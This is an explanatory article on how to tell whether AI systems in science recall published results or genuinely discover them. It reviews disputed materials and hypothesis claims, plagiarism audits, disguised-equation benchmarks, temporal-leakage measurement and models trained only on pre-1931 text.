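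Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the claims and concluded that two thirds of the reported successes were probably known materials. The main source of error was disorder, which occurs in many crystals when two elements occupy the same set of positions at random. Computer models usually assign one element to each position, so they describe an ordered version of a material that is really mixed. Comparing the two descriptions can make one material look like two.

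In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later acknowledged the concerns about the identification of the compounds and their novelty. They also changed "novel materials" in the paper's title to "inorganic materials".

Microsoft's researchers knew about this problem when they developed MatterGen, an AI system that generates crystal structures with requested properties. They wrote a program to recognise ordered versions of the same disordered material. *MatterGen*, Microsoft's announcement of the system, presents TaCr₂O₆, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, as a novel material that a partner laboratory had made. It adds the caveat that the tantalum and chromium in the sample were disordered.

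Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, identified the sample as a member of a family that chemists have known since 1971. The data that MatterGen's developers used to check for novelty included a disordered compound with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium, and the training data included ordered versions of it. The old and new structures look different at first, but they match when one is rotated by 90 degrees.

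Juelsholt also reanalysed the published X-ray data. The original analysis had treated the atoms as motionless, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated composition. Tantalum makes up 33% of the metal atoms in the predicted compound and 50% in the old one. Juelsholt's estimate for the sample was 43%, which is closer to the old compound, though he cautions that the measurement may need repeating.

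Juelsholt slightly overstates the evidence when he writes in his article's subtitle that MatterGen "predicts compounds from the training dataset". Nobody had reported the exact composition that MatterGen proposed, and chemists disagree about whether a new mixture within a known family counts as a new material. Apart from some iron compounds that are probably also disordered versions of known structures, Juelsholt found no other published MatterGen prediction that matched an earlier report. He didn't contact the developers before publishing, so the article lacks their response. Even so, the claim that the material is novel is hard to defend, especially since MatterGen had designed it to resist compression and the 1971 compound is also harder to compress.

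Both disputes involve real samples, so the experiments still provide evidence about the materials, unlike a recalled claim about an experiment. The comparison with earlier work failed because the same material can have more than one description.

### A hypothesis from published parts

Some cases fall between recall and discovery. King recounts how Don Swanson proposed in 1986 that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. Earlier papers had linked fish oil to blood viscosity and others had linked viscosity to the syndrome, but the hypothesis was new because no paper had connected fish oil to the syndrome.

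Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents that propose, debate and rank hypotheses, produced a similar case in February 2025. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, but had not yet published the answer. They had found that the DNA gets into a protein shell but needs a tail to enter a new cell, and that it takes tails from a range of viruses that infect bacteria. The co-scientist ranked this explanation first after two days.

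News reports presented this as a machine solving a ten-year problem in 48 hours. Critics pointed out that Penadés's group had already published a paper in 2023 on how this DNA takes tails from viruses, and that the system had been given that paper. The remaining step, from tails in general to tails from many kinds of virus, was much shorter than the reports implied. Penadés answered that the pieces had been public, but separately, and that the system had put them together.

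That is a fair description of a useful result, but the time saved depends on how much of the answer was in the supplied material. The evidence that the mechanism is real came from the laboratory's experiments, not from the proposal.

### Experts who went looking for the source

Reviewers can easily miss a recalled idea when it is reworded. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts in natural language processing to assume that AI-written research documents were plagiarised and to look for the sources. Of the 50 documents, 36 were new proposals written with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 14 were examples that earlier studies had published to showcase their systems.

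The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a one-to-one match with the methods in one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant that much of the method combined two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the earlier papers' authors to confirm every score of 4 or 5. After this step, 12 of the 50 documents (24%) still had a 4 or 5. Including cases where they couldn't reach the earlier authors raises the share to 36%. Five of the 14 showcase examples were among the confirmed cases.

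One of the five proposals was for a way to measure how uncertain a language model is about its answers. Its "resonance graph" was a new name for the weighted adjacency matrix (a table of how strongly each pair of items is connected) in a 2023 paper. The other steps also matched that paper, and its authors agreed. Expert reviewers in the earlier study had rated the proposal for novelty without noticing the match.

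A reviewer who rates novelty compares the proposal with whatever work comes to mind, and gives it a high score if nothing similar does. New terminology makes the reviewer less likely to think of similar work. A reviewer who has to find a source must translate the method into standard terms and search for it. This gives others a named paper to compare with the proposal, rather than only the reviewer's opinion.

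Gupta and Pruthi's tests of automatic detectors also suggest that finding the source is the hard part. They had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers and measured how many of these each method caught:

| Task | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare the copy with its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| Search an academic database, then compare | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Identify the source from memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

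The commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin and the academic search system OpenScholar caught none of the 36 copies in a smaller set. All the test documents were copies, so these figures don't show how often a detector would flag original work. The models are also old, and current ones search much better.

Telling experts to presume plagiarism can make them see too much of it. In four cases, researchers whose work was the supposed source lowered the score by at least two points, which is why their confirmation matters. The study shows that AI-written proposals often borrow heavily without credit, but it can't show that they do so more often than human-written proposals, because it didn't include any.

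### How to search for prior work

A search for prior work should try to find a paper that already reports the claimed result. These steps are based on what worked or failed in the cases above.

1. **Restate the result in plain, standard terms.** Remove any names that the agent coined, and write down the exact conditions and conclusion. For a solved problem, check that the agent answered the question its author intended.
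2. **Ask a model with a search tool to find the source.** Use a new session, describe the result without calling it new, and ask for a paper that contains it. Repeat this with different wording and a different model. The label "open" should not end the search.
3. **Look for broader results and other vocabularies.** The paper that settles Erdős Problem 515 proves a more general theorem and mentions neither Erdős nor his question. GPT-5 still found it, because the theorem covers the problem as a special case.
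4. **Follow the citations.** Start with the paper that posed the question and look at the later papers that cite it. For Problem 339, this would have meant sorting through about 700 citations, but GPT-5 Pro found the solution on its first attempt. Include older papers and other languages. The solution to Problem 1043 is in a side comment in a 1961 paper that relies on earlier work in German.
5. **Search for the object as well as the text.** For a material, compare the measured pattern with known materials that contain the same elements, including disordered ones and those with slightly different proportions.
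6. **Read the paper that the search finds.** A model can overstate how much of a question an earlier result answers, and a single definition can decide whether the result applies.
7. **Show the result to specialists before announcing it.** Ask them where they have seen it before, not whether it seems new.

A result may already be known even if a literature search finds no earlier paper. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an earlier paper exists, close to the share in the Erdős register, and that the search would find such a paper half the time. After an unsuccessful search, the chance that one exists is 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.70), or about 18%. If the search would find it nine times in ten, the chance falls to about 4%.

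Bloom and the mathematician Terence Tao have started posting unsuccessful searches on the Erdős website. Bubeck and colleagues call such a record a "soft certificate" that a solution probably isn't in the literature. It is most useful when it lists the queries, databases, models and date, so that others can search elsewhere. A paper can then state that its authors found no earlier proof in those places, and readers can check that claim.

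## Testing for recall by disguising or changing the problem

A literature search can show that somebody has already published a result, but not whether the model recalled it or worked it out. A tester can investigate this by withholding the data, disguising the problem or changing the correct answer. These tests are easiest to follow in equation discovery, where a system looks for a formula that fits measurements, because the tester knows the right formula.

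Researchers often test such systems on AI-Feynman, a collection of about a hundred textbook physics equations. In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that a small language model's error on these equations dropped sharply within its first few attempts. A gradual search would have lowered the error more slowly, so the model was probably writing down formulas it already knew.

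### Four tests on the law of gravity

According to Newton, two bodies with masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at a distance *r* attract each other with a force

F = G × *m*₁ × *m*₂ ÷ *r*²

where G is a constant. Suppose an agent receives a table of masses, distances and forces and returns this formula. Did it need the table?

The easiest test is to ask for the formula without providing the data. The tester opens a new session, lists the variables with their units and asks how the force depends on the others. Any current model will write down Newton's law, so the agent could have answered from memory, though this doesn't prove that it did.

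The tester can also rename the variables, giving the agent the same table with columns *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂ and *y* and not mentioning gravity. The agent then has to notice that *y* doubles when *x*₀ doubles and falls to a quarter when *x*₂ doubles. The tester should also change the units, because the agent could recognize the law from the value of G, 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹.

The next test is to transform the law, for example by making the distance the output:

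*r* = √(G × *m*₁ × *m*₂ ÷ F)

Textbooks rarely print this version, but a model that recognises the law can derive it in one line of algebra. Renaming the variables as well makes the test work better.

The test that takes the most work is to invent a world with a different law and generate new data from it. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark called NewtonBench, where the force weakens with distance as 1/*r*^1.5 instead of 1/*r*², so doubling the distance leaves 35% of the force instead of 25%. A model that recognizes the original problem can still recall the right answer in the other tests, but here the answer it recalls is wrong.

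### Asking for the formula without the data

Huang and colleagues used the test that takes the least effort to run. They tried it on 14 models and 118 problems from current research in six disciplines. For each problem, the model got the name, units, description and typical range of every variable, but no measurements. It had to write the standard formula as a short program five times.

GPT-4.1 then compared each attempt with the best-performing published formula. The constants could differ, but the variables, the exponents, the number of terms and the general type of formula had to match. If at least three of the five attempts matched, the formula counted as recalled.

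Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most formulas, 44.1%, compared with 33.9% for GPT-6 and 15.3% for the much older GPT-4o-mini. Eleven formulas (9.3%) were recalled by all 14 models, and 46 (39.0%) by none. The test detects recall where one would expect it, since ten OpenAI models recalled an average of 58.8% of the AI-Feynman equations and 28.3% of the research formulas. In a sample of 135, the judge's decisions matched the majority view of five experts 89% of the time.

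A formula that fails this test may still be in the model's memory. If a model writes the right formula in a share *q* of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of counting as recalled = 10*q*³(1 − *q*)² + 5*q*⁴(1 − *q*) + *q*⁵

If *q* = 0.1 for a formula, a model has a less than 1% chance of counting as recalling it. Even if this were true of all 14 models, there would be an 89% chance that none of them counted as recalling the formula. Yet an agent that proposes 20 formulas at the same rate has an 88% chance of including the right one, and it can then use the data to find which one fits. The wording also matters. For example, GPT-5 failed to mention Noga Alon's theorem in one session, and GPT-5 Pro named it in another.

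If an agent recalled a formula, that undermines the claim that the agent discovered it. But if the formula predicts new measurements well, those measurements still support it.

### Renaming the variables

*LLM-ACES* (Abhyankar, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model depends on names. It used ODEBench, a set of 63 systems of differential equations, which describe how quantities such as animal populations change over time. The model Qwen3-32B proposed equations over 100 rounds, and in each round it received its previous best equation and that equation's error.

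The model recovered 17 of the 63 systems exactly when given the original names of the systems and variables. After Abhyankar and colleagues replaced those names with generic labels and removed every technical term from the instructions, it recovered only 2.

They attribute the difference to recall, which probably explains much of it. However, the names also carry information that a scientist would properly use. Someone who knows that two variables are the numbers of foxes and rabbits will try a term for their encounters, even if they have never seen the published equation. Units also help, since they rule out formulas that add a mass to a distance. A model that gets little feedback beyond an error score depends heavily on this information. A useful intermediate version of the problem would keep the field and the units but drop the name of the system, so that a tester could separate general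 knowledge from recall of one equation.

It also helps to check that the disguised problem can be solved from the data. PySR searches for formulas without a language model, so it can't recall published equations. Abhyankar and colleagues found that a version of PySR that could choose additional measurements recovered the right form for 62.3% of the equations in ODEBench. Their own system, in which a language model only suggests which mathematical operations PySR should try, reached 70.8%. Most of the equations can therefore be recovered without names, at least with well-chosen data.

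PySR is a useful control on familiar problems too. In *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026), 92.2% of PySR's predictions on AI-Feynman were within 10% of the true value when it ran by itself, and 95.8% were when a language model directed the search. A good score on textbook equations is therefore possible without recall, but a language model with the same score may still have recalled the equations.

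### Transforming known laws

Shojaee and colleagues built LLM-SRBench to make recall harder. For 111 of its 239 problems, they took AI-Feynman equations, swapped the output with one of the inputs and solved for the new output, as in the gravity example. They kept only equations that had an exact solution and were about as complex as the originals, and they dropped those that a language model could solve without data.

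The other 128 problems combine familiar terms with invented ones. In chemistry, for instance, a reaction rate might include the standard term −*kA*, where *A* is a concentration, and an unusual one such as *kA*² ÷ (1 + *βA*⁴). Two experts checked that the results were plausible.

The best system in 2025 found the right formula for 31.5% of the transformed problems, and the best result on the invented ones was 28.1%. These systems ran on models that are now old and were small or cheap even then. Later scores are hard to compare with these results. In *A-SR*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) raised the average on the invented problems from 25.8% to 48.3% with the small model Llama 3.1 8B, but they counted accurate predictions, not correct formulas. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) counted correct formulas, with GPT-5 as the judge, and reported single-digit percentages for every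 method it tested. An equation can predict well and still have the wrong form, so both results can be right.

Zhao and colleagues' scores also show that transforming a law disguises it poorly. When they prompted Llama for a formula without their search procedure, it predicted accurately on 34% of the transformed problems, and the full system reached only 41%. On the invented problems, direct prompting averaged about 8%, compared with 48% for the full system. The search added much less on the transformed problems, where the model could rearrange a known law.

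Even invented problems can enter training data once they are published. Shojaee and colleagues released theirs in 2025, so a model with a later knowledge cutoff may have trained on the answers.

### Inventing a different law

Huang and colleagues tested models on laws that nobody had published by building a simulated world for each of 118 problems. Language models proposed variations on a published formula, typically by adding a term, and one plausible variation became the true law of that world. The researchers fitted its constants to real measurements and added realistic noise. The tested models started without data and chose which measurements to take, up to a fixed number.

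A judge then compared each submitted formula with the true law. Finding the published part earned half marks, and full marks required every added term as well. The judge ignored how well the formula predicted, and a variation on the gravity example shows why. Suppose the true law is

F = *k* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ ÷ *r*² × e^(−*r*/10)

If an agent measures only at distances between 0.1 and 1, the new factor stays between 0.90 and 0.99. Newton's formula with a slightly smaller constant is then accurate to within 5%, and the agent may mistake the remaining error for noise. At a distance of 20, the same formula gives a force seven times too large.

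Models recovered the published form in 92% of runs on problems whose formula all 14 models had recalled, and in 61% on problems whose formula none had recalled. They recovered the full law in 12% to 13% of runs, regardless of how well known the published formula was. On a problem about the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how much light a substance absorbs, every model found the published form, but none found the rest of the full law.

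Memory therefore seems to help with the familiar part of a law but not with the new part. The comparison doesn't prove that recall caused the drop from 92% to 61%, because famous formulas may also be simpler. For the 61%, models may have worked out the formulas from the measurements, or they may have recognised them from memory once the data narrowed the options.

Of the runs that found the published form, about 13% went on to find the full law when the formula was among the best known, compared with about 20% when no model had recalled the formula. Models may be more likely to stop looking once they find a familiar formula. But the best-known group has only 11 problems, and their added terms may have been harder to detect.

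The results also don't rule out that language models can find new laws. The 12% to 13% average includes small and old models. GPT-6 recovered the full law on 42% of all problems and on 39% of those whose formula no model had recalled, even though it ran at a medium reasoning setting and had at most 30 turns.

Altered laws also have a weakness because they keep most of the original law. In the version of gravity with *r*^1.5, an agent can recall that the force is proportional to both masses and falls with some power of the distance, so it only has to measure the exponent. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) criticises earlier interactive benchmarks for mostly presenting standard laws with changed parameters and telling the agent which variables matter. In its own worlds, agents release test particles, watch how they move and try to work out an unusual force law. An agent can still recall the general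 idea of a force, as a human physicist would.

A set of altered worlds should also include an unaltered one. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) describes simulated rooms that each break one physical law, plus a room with ordinary physics. An agent that has learned to expect a broken law may report one in the ordinary room too. Without that room, its successes in the others would look better than they are.

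### Research problems without a single right answer

Most research problems have many possible solutions, which makes recall harder to detect. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) turned the abstracts of 1,214 machine learning papers into problem statements that left out the solution. Language models then proposed methods without internet access, and an LLM judge assessed them. More than 70% of the proposals from the strongest model, GPT-OSS-120B, counted as successful, but at most about 19% matched the paper's method. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the models were solving problems and not just recalling answers.

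The figures don't rule out recall, because the judge compared each proposal with only one paper. If a model recalls a method from a different paper, its proposal counts as a success and not as a rediscovery. One of the study's examples fits this pattern. The task was to make a type of neural network report its uncertainty reliably, and the published solution borrowed an idea from neuroscience. Both models instead proposed established statistical methods, which were sound but came from a well-studied area.

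An answer that matches the paper doesn't prove recall either. On another problem, two models separately arrived at the published idea of moving a memory system into curved space. The models may have seen the idea somewhere, or it may be a natural step for anyone who knows both subjects. Mishra and colleagues chose models with knowledge cutoffs before the conference's submission deadline, but acknowledge that some papers may have been online earlier.

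The success rate is uncertain too, because nobody implemented the proposals, and using a different judge raised the rate for one setup from 74% to 84%. In a separate comparison on newer problems, 20 researchers rated the models' proposals original more often than the published ones. But the researchers agreed only slightly more than expected by chance, and unlike Gupta and Pruthi's experts, they weren't looking for sources. A stronger test would search the literature for every successful proposal and count a match with any earlier paper.

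### The dispute over Centaur

A model can also get good results without recalling specific answers, by relying on patterns that have little to do with the task. Critics have argued that Centaur does this. Centaur is a language model that cognitive scientists trained on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Given the record of a person's session, it predicted their next choice better than models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments, even for people who weren't in its training data.

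In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) removed the description of the task and found that Centaur could still beat the specialised models. They conclude that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in a person's earlier choices.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the prompts for the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. They deleted the instructions, deleted everything except people's earlier choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J. A model that followed this order would predict people's choices badly, but Centaur still predicted them better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When given only the earlier choices, it did so on two of the four. Liu and Ding take this as evidence that Centaur relies on superficial patterns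 and doesn't understand the instructions, although it predicted best with the original text.

The instruction in Liu and Ding's test named the letter J, and they measured how well Centaur predicted people's choices, whether or not those choices were correct. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* misstates the instruction as "Please choose option A" and wrongly reports that Centaur kept choosing the correct answers.

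The test with the order is weaker evidence than it looks, because the text below the order still recorded a person who often pressed other keys. The best prediction for that person's next choice isn't always J, so even a model that interpreted the order correctly could predict better by ignoring it. The test with only the earlier choices is stronger evidence, because it measures how well a model can predict the next choice from those choices alone.

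Centaur's developers had not answered Live Science's questions when it published the article. The closest thing to a reply comes from Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained smaller models on the same data, removed information step by step in 27 experiments and calculated how much of the models' predictive ability remained:

retention = (error when guessing − error with text removed) ÷ (error when guessing − error with full text)

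A retention of 1 means the model lost nothing, and 0 means it did no better than guessing. Without the instructions, retention was 0.84. When Oh and Gobet also replaced what people saw and the results they got with placeholders such as "some points", retention fell to −0.12. With only the earlier choices and a minimal list of options, it was −0.26. The instructions therefore matter little, as Liu and Ding found, but on average these models depend on the content of the experiment. Earlier choices were enough in some of the tasks the critics picked, but not in most others.

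One problem with this kind of test is that part of the drop in scores comes from the strangeness of the altered text rather than the missing content. A model that only lacked information could still guess and score 0. These models scored below 0, so the altered text must have misled them. Strangeness may lower scores on equations with renamed variables too. Oh and Gobet's models are also much smaller than Centaur, so their results don't settle how Centaur works.

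### Changing the data of a real study

A reader who has the data and access to the agent can run a simple version of these tests. To test a formula, the reader first asks the same model for it several times, in new sessions without the data. If the model produces the formula even once, the agent may have recalled it.

The next step is to change the data, which doesn't require a simulator. Multiplying every measured force by the square root of the distance turns an inverse-square law into one with *r*^1.5 in the denominator, and keeps the noise from the real measurements. An agent that still reports *r*² is not getting its answer from the data.

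The same approach works for the invented reminder study, where patients who got a text message missed fewer appointments. If the reader swaps the two group labels, the file shows that reminders make patients miss more appointments. The agent should then analyse both versions several times, each time in a new session with the same instructions. If it reports that reminders help for both versions, its conclusion doesn't come from the file. An agent that reports the harmful effect and adds that it contradicts earlier research passes, because it still based its conclusion on the data.

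## Testing for recall by limiting what the model could have seen

A tester can restrict what the model could have read instead of disguising or altering the problem. In a time-split test, the tester chooses a date, withholds everything published after it, asks for a result that appeared later, and compares the answer with the withheld publications. If the model had no access to those publications, it can't have recalled the result from them.

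*ShadowMiner v1* (2026) reports such a test of a system that proposes research hypotheses. The developers couldn't find the knowledge cutoff of the model they used, GLM-4.7, so they used its release date, 22 December 2025, instead, since training ends before release. Of the system's 103 hypotheses, 40 (39%) appeared in papers published after 1 January 2026.

That share is hard to interpret. The developers caution that they tested whether language models judged the matches consistently, but not whether the judgments were right. Papers published in January also describe work from the year before, so the training data may already have included a talk or an early draft.

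### How later information gets in

Temporal leakage is information from after a stated date entering a task meant to use only what was known by then. It can happen in several ways:

- The model's training data extend past the date.
- A search tool returns later text. The recorded publication date may be wrong, or someone may have added a paragraph to an old page.
- An archive gives a document too early a date.
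- An old book contains a later editor's introduction or footnotes.
- The person who writes the question knows the outcome.

The last problem remains even if every document has the right date. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) compared AI-generated questions about astronomy with papers from 2021 to 2026. One simple method used hindsight to pick highly cited papers and asked whether their conclusions held. An LLM judge counted 30% of that method's questions as answered, the highest rate of any method, but researchers re-examine famous results anyway.

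In the same study, a language model that wrote questions directly came closest to the wording of the later papers, with a similarity score of 0.732 compared with 0.593 to 0.668 for the other methods. This suggests that it had seen those papers in training. Yet the later papers fully answered none of its questions and partly answered 90%, because the questions were broad. Close resemblance to later work can therefore result from training on that work rather than from predicting it.

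Developers can also cause leakage by training a system on later papers. In *IdeaScientist*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) stopped their system from searching papers published after 1 January 2026. But they trained one version on 14,500 papers from after that date, rewarding it partly for proposals that resembled those papers, and tested it on 277 other papers from the same period. That version could have learned which methods became popular in 2026 without seeing any of the test papers.

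### Scoring each claim for leakage

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) measured leakage on 2,769 yes-or-no forecasting questions. Three models (Qwen3.5-35B, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4) had to forecast each outcome using only information public by a given date and explain their reasoning.

An automated procedure splits each explanation into single claims and looks up when each claim first became public. A claim leaks if that happened after the given date. Because some claims barely affect the forecast, the procedure weights each one by its Shapley value. This is the amount by which the claim improves the forecast's score, averaged over every order in which the model could receive the claims. Then, ignoring minus signs,

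leakage = total weight of leaked claims ÷ total weight of all claims

Suppose a model has to forecast, as of December 2019, whether an airline's shares will fall. Its forecast includes the claims that the airline has large debts and that countries closed their borders in March 2020. The debt claim alone raises the forecast's score by 0.10, the border claim alone by 0.30, and the two together by 0.36. The debt claim adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.06 if it comes second, an average of 0.08. The border claim adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.26 if it comes second, an average of 0.28. Leakage is 0.28 ÷ 0.36, or 78%, even though only one of the two claims leaked.

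The models could have learned the outcomes of 1,942 questions in training, because those questions resolved before the models' knowledge cutoffs. The other 827 resolved after every model's cutoff and served as a control. No model can have memorised those outcomes, so any substantial leakage there must come from search results or scoring errors.

Zhang and colleagues compared four methods. The first simply instructed the model to use nothing from after the date, and the second also had it review its own claims. The third added a search tool limited to earlier pages. The fourth, their own system TimeSPEC, combines this dated search with a check of every claim. It discards claims that leak, searches again for older evidence, and makes the final forecast from the question and the remaining claims. The table gives the range across the three models:

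| Method | Leakage, outcomes before cutoff | Leakage, outcomes after cutoff | Accuracy, outcomes before cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction only | 1.0–5.2% | 0.2–0.6% | 80.5–86.8% |
| Instruction and self-review | 0.8–1.7% | 0.2–0.5% | 79.9–86.8% |
| Dated search | 4.7–13.1% | 16.7–18.5% | 84.2–87.8% |
| TimeSPEC | 0.8–1.8% | 2.7–4.2% | 83.9–87.4% |

Accuracy here is 100% minus the squared error of the forecast, so a forecaster who always answers "50%" scores 75%.

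The near-zero control scores without search indicate that the procedure raises few false alarms. Dated search made every model more accurate but also caused the most leakage. On the control questions, 17% to 19% of the weight came from later information that the models can't have memorised, so the date filter must have let it through. On the earlier questions, TimeSPEC removed 83% to 89% of the leakage from dated search and lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.5 points.

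Filtering lowers scores more when older evidence is less useful. In one task, Qwen had to rank companies by their share returns from December 2019 to June 2020, using only information from before the Covid-19 pandemic. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1. Qwen scored 0.724 with dated search, with 73% of the weight on leaked claims, and 0.613 with TimeSPEC. On US Supreme Court decisions, where the relevant precedents are public long before the ruling, the score hardly changed, from 0.835 with dated search to 0.818 with TimeSPEC.

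Zhang and colleagues describe the filtered share rankings as what an honest analyst could have produced before the pandemic. That claim is too strong, because 12% of the weight still came from leaked claims and the procedure checks only the written explanation. A model that learned about the crash in training can rank an airline last for that reason but cite its debts instead. TimeSPEC's final step uses a model that still contains this information, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the system blocks leaked information without removing it.

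### Why telling a model to forget is a weak check

How well an instruction works depends on its wording and position. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, found that models leaked less when told to use only information from before 1 May 2009 than when told to assume that it was 1 May 2009, although both instructions set the same limit. Putting the instruction before the question also worked better than putting it after.

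Models asked to describe Twitter as of May 2015 mentioned Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of the company, and more capable models were no less likely to include later information. An instruction can make an answer sound as if it came from 2015, but it doesn't make the model check the date of each fact.

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that instructions to ignore later knowledge are especially unreliable when that knowledge is only causally related to the question. For example, a question about airline shares doesn't mention a pandemic, so the model has no cue to leave the pandemic out. The tester also can't tell from the answer whether the model complied, because a model can use a fact without stating it.

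Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, instead train models to avoid later evidence. For each practice question, the model writes a group of answers, each with a list of dated evidence. A program counts the items from after the limit. If any answer in the group contains such an item, each answer earns

reward = e^(−0.5*n*)

where *n* is the number of leaked items in that answer. An answer with none earns 1, one leaked item lowers the reward to 0.61, and two lower it to 0.37. The reward depends on the quality of the forecasts only when the whole group is clean. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of leaking, a group of eight is clean 43% of the time, so the model must nearly stop leaking before most of its training rewards better forecasts.

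TEMPO reduced leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7% on share rankings, athletes' salaries and court cases. Performance rose by 6% to 13% on the tasks where older evidence is informative. Zhang and Stadie attribute the gain to better use of that evidence. However, the training also rewards the model for giving the correct outcome, which it may remember, so the model could learn to rely on its memory and cite older evidence as support. The leakage count would miss this. Testing the model on questions that resolve after its cutoff can separate the two explanations.

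### Models trained only on old text

A model trained only on text from before a certain date has no later knowledge to suppress. In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released such a model, which they describe in *Introducing talkie* (2026). It has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained it on 260 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents.

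Levine and colleagues filtered out documents with anachronistic wording, but some later information remained. An earlier, smaller version of their model had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal of the 1930s. The 13-billion-parameter version had also learned some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Misdated documents and later editors' notes are likely sources. Conversational training may also have introduced modern influence, because Claude models rated the model's answers and took part in practice chats.

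Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found that their model, TypewriterLM, had information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 despite its 1913 cutoff. They traced both leaks to the library catalogue, which dated some journals and other series by the year they began, so volumes from decades later passed the filter.

They also asked several such models about 1,744 historical events. A strict score required the right year and correct information beyond the wording of the question:

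| Model | Cutoff | Events before cutoff recalled | Events after cutoff recalled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| talkie | 1930 | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 0.0% |

When answers did not have to include the year, talkie recalled 0.9% of the later events. A score of zero is weak evidence that a model's training data contains no later text if the model also recalls few events from before its cutoff. If GPT-1900's training data covered 12 later events and it had a 5.6% chance of recalling each, the chance of it recalling none would be 0.944¹², or about 50%.

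Models of this kind can provide evidence unavailable from a modern model. Levine and colleagues showed theirs a few programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked for new ones. Given a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Text from the 1940s that leaked into the training data could not have supplied that answer. But all the model's correct programs were either small edits like this one or single simple lines.

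### The 1911 test

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would consider a system that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

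The closest attempt described so far is Machina Mirabilis, a project by the independent researcher Michael Hla. His model GPT-1900 has 3.29 billion parameters, a quarter of talkie's size. Hla wanted to see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. He described observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and a thought experiment about an elevator.

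The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, producing plausible physics language without connecting the observations.

Even the near miss is hard to credit to the model. Nineteenth-century books discuss Newton's theory that light consists of particles, so old texts contained a similar idea. Hla also chose observations that physicists now know to be important. One prompt used an elevator-type argument that Einstein thought of only in 1907, so it supplied part of the later answer.

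GPT-1900's training data weren't fully clean either. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the page for a stricter version, says the standard version's data included some text from after 1900. Hla trained the stricter version from a separate base and filtered its physics texts for anachronisms. Instruction training was another source of contamination. According to Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, it used answers written freely by modern language models. Another version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, was rewarded for reasoning about observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain. Such training may improve a model's answers, but it also directs the model towards problems selected with hindsight.

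Hla trained another model, with a later cutoff, on about 40 billion tokens. According to its Hugging Face page, *GPT-1905* by mhla, the model covers Max Planck's early work on radiation but not special relativity or the photon. It is a better starting point for asking about light quanta because Einstein also had Planck's work to build on.

On grade-school science questions, the base version of GPT-1900 got 36.7% of an easier set right and 23.9% of a harder set. The second score is about what guessing among four answers would give. If a model this weak failed the 1911 test, the failure would reveal little about AI in general. A success would be impressive, but the tester would first have to search the training data for misdated physics books, since a single textbook from 1920 could contain the answer.

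### Removing one result from a modern model

*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes removing a single result from a capable model instead of withholding all later text. Unlearning is further training intended to make a model lose particular knowledge, and ablation means removing a part to see what depends on it. The test has four steps:

1. List the target result and everything from which the model could easily reconstruct it. This "forget-closure" includes paraphrases, proofs, supporting results and chains of facts that together imply the target.
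2. Train the model to remove all of this from its parameters, not merely to avoid saying it.
3. Look for traces, including in the model's internal activity.
4. Supply only permitted assumptions and tools, and ask for a derivation.

If the tester has removed every form of the result from the training data and the model still derives it, the model has done more than recall it. To remove Pythagoras's theorem, for example, the tester would also have to remove the formula for the distance between two points, the identity sin²*x* + cos²*x* = 1 and lists of right-angled triangles with sides such as 3, 4 and 5.

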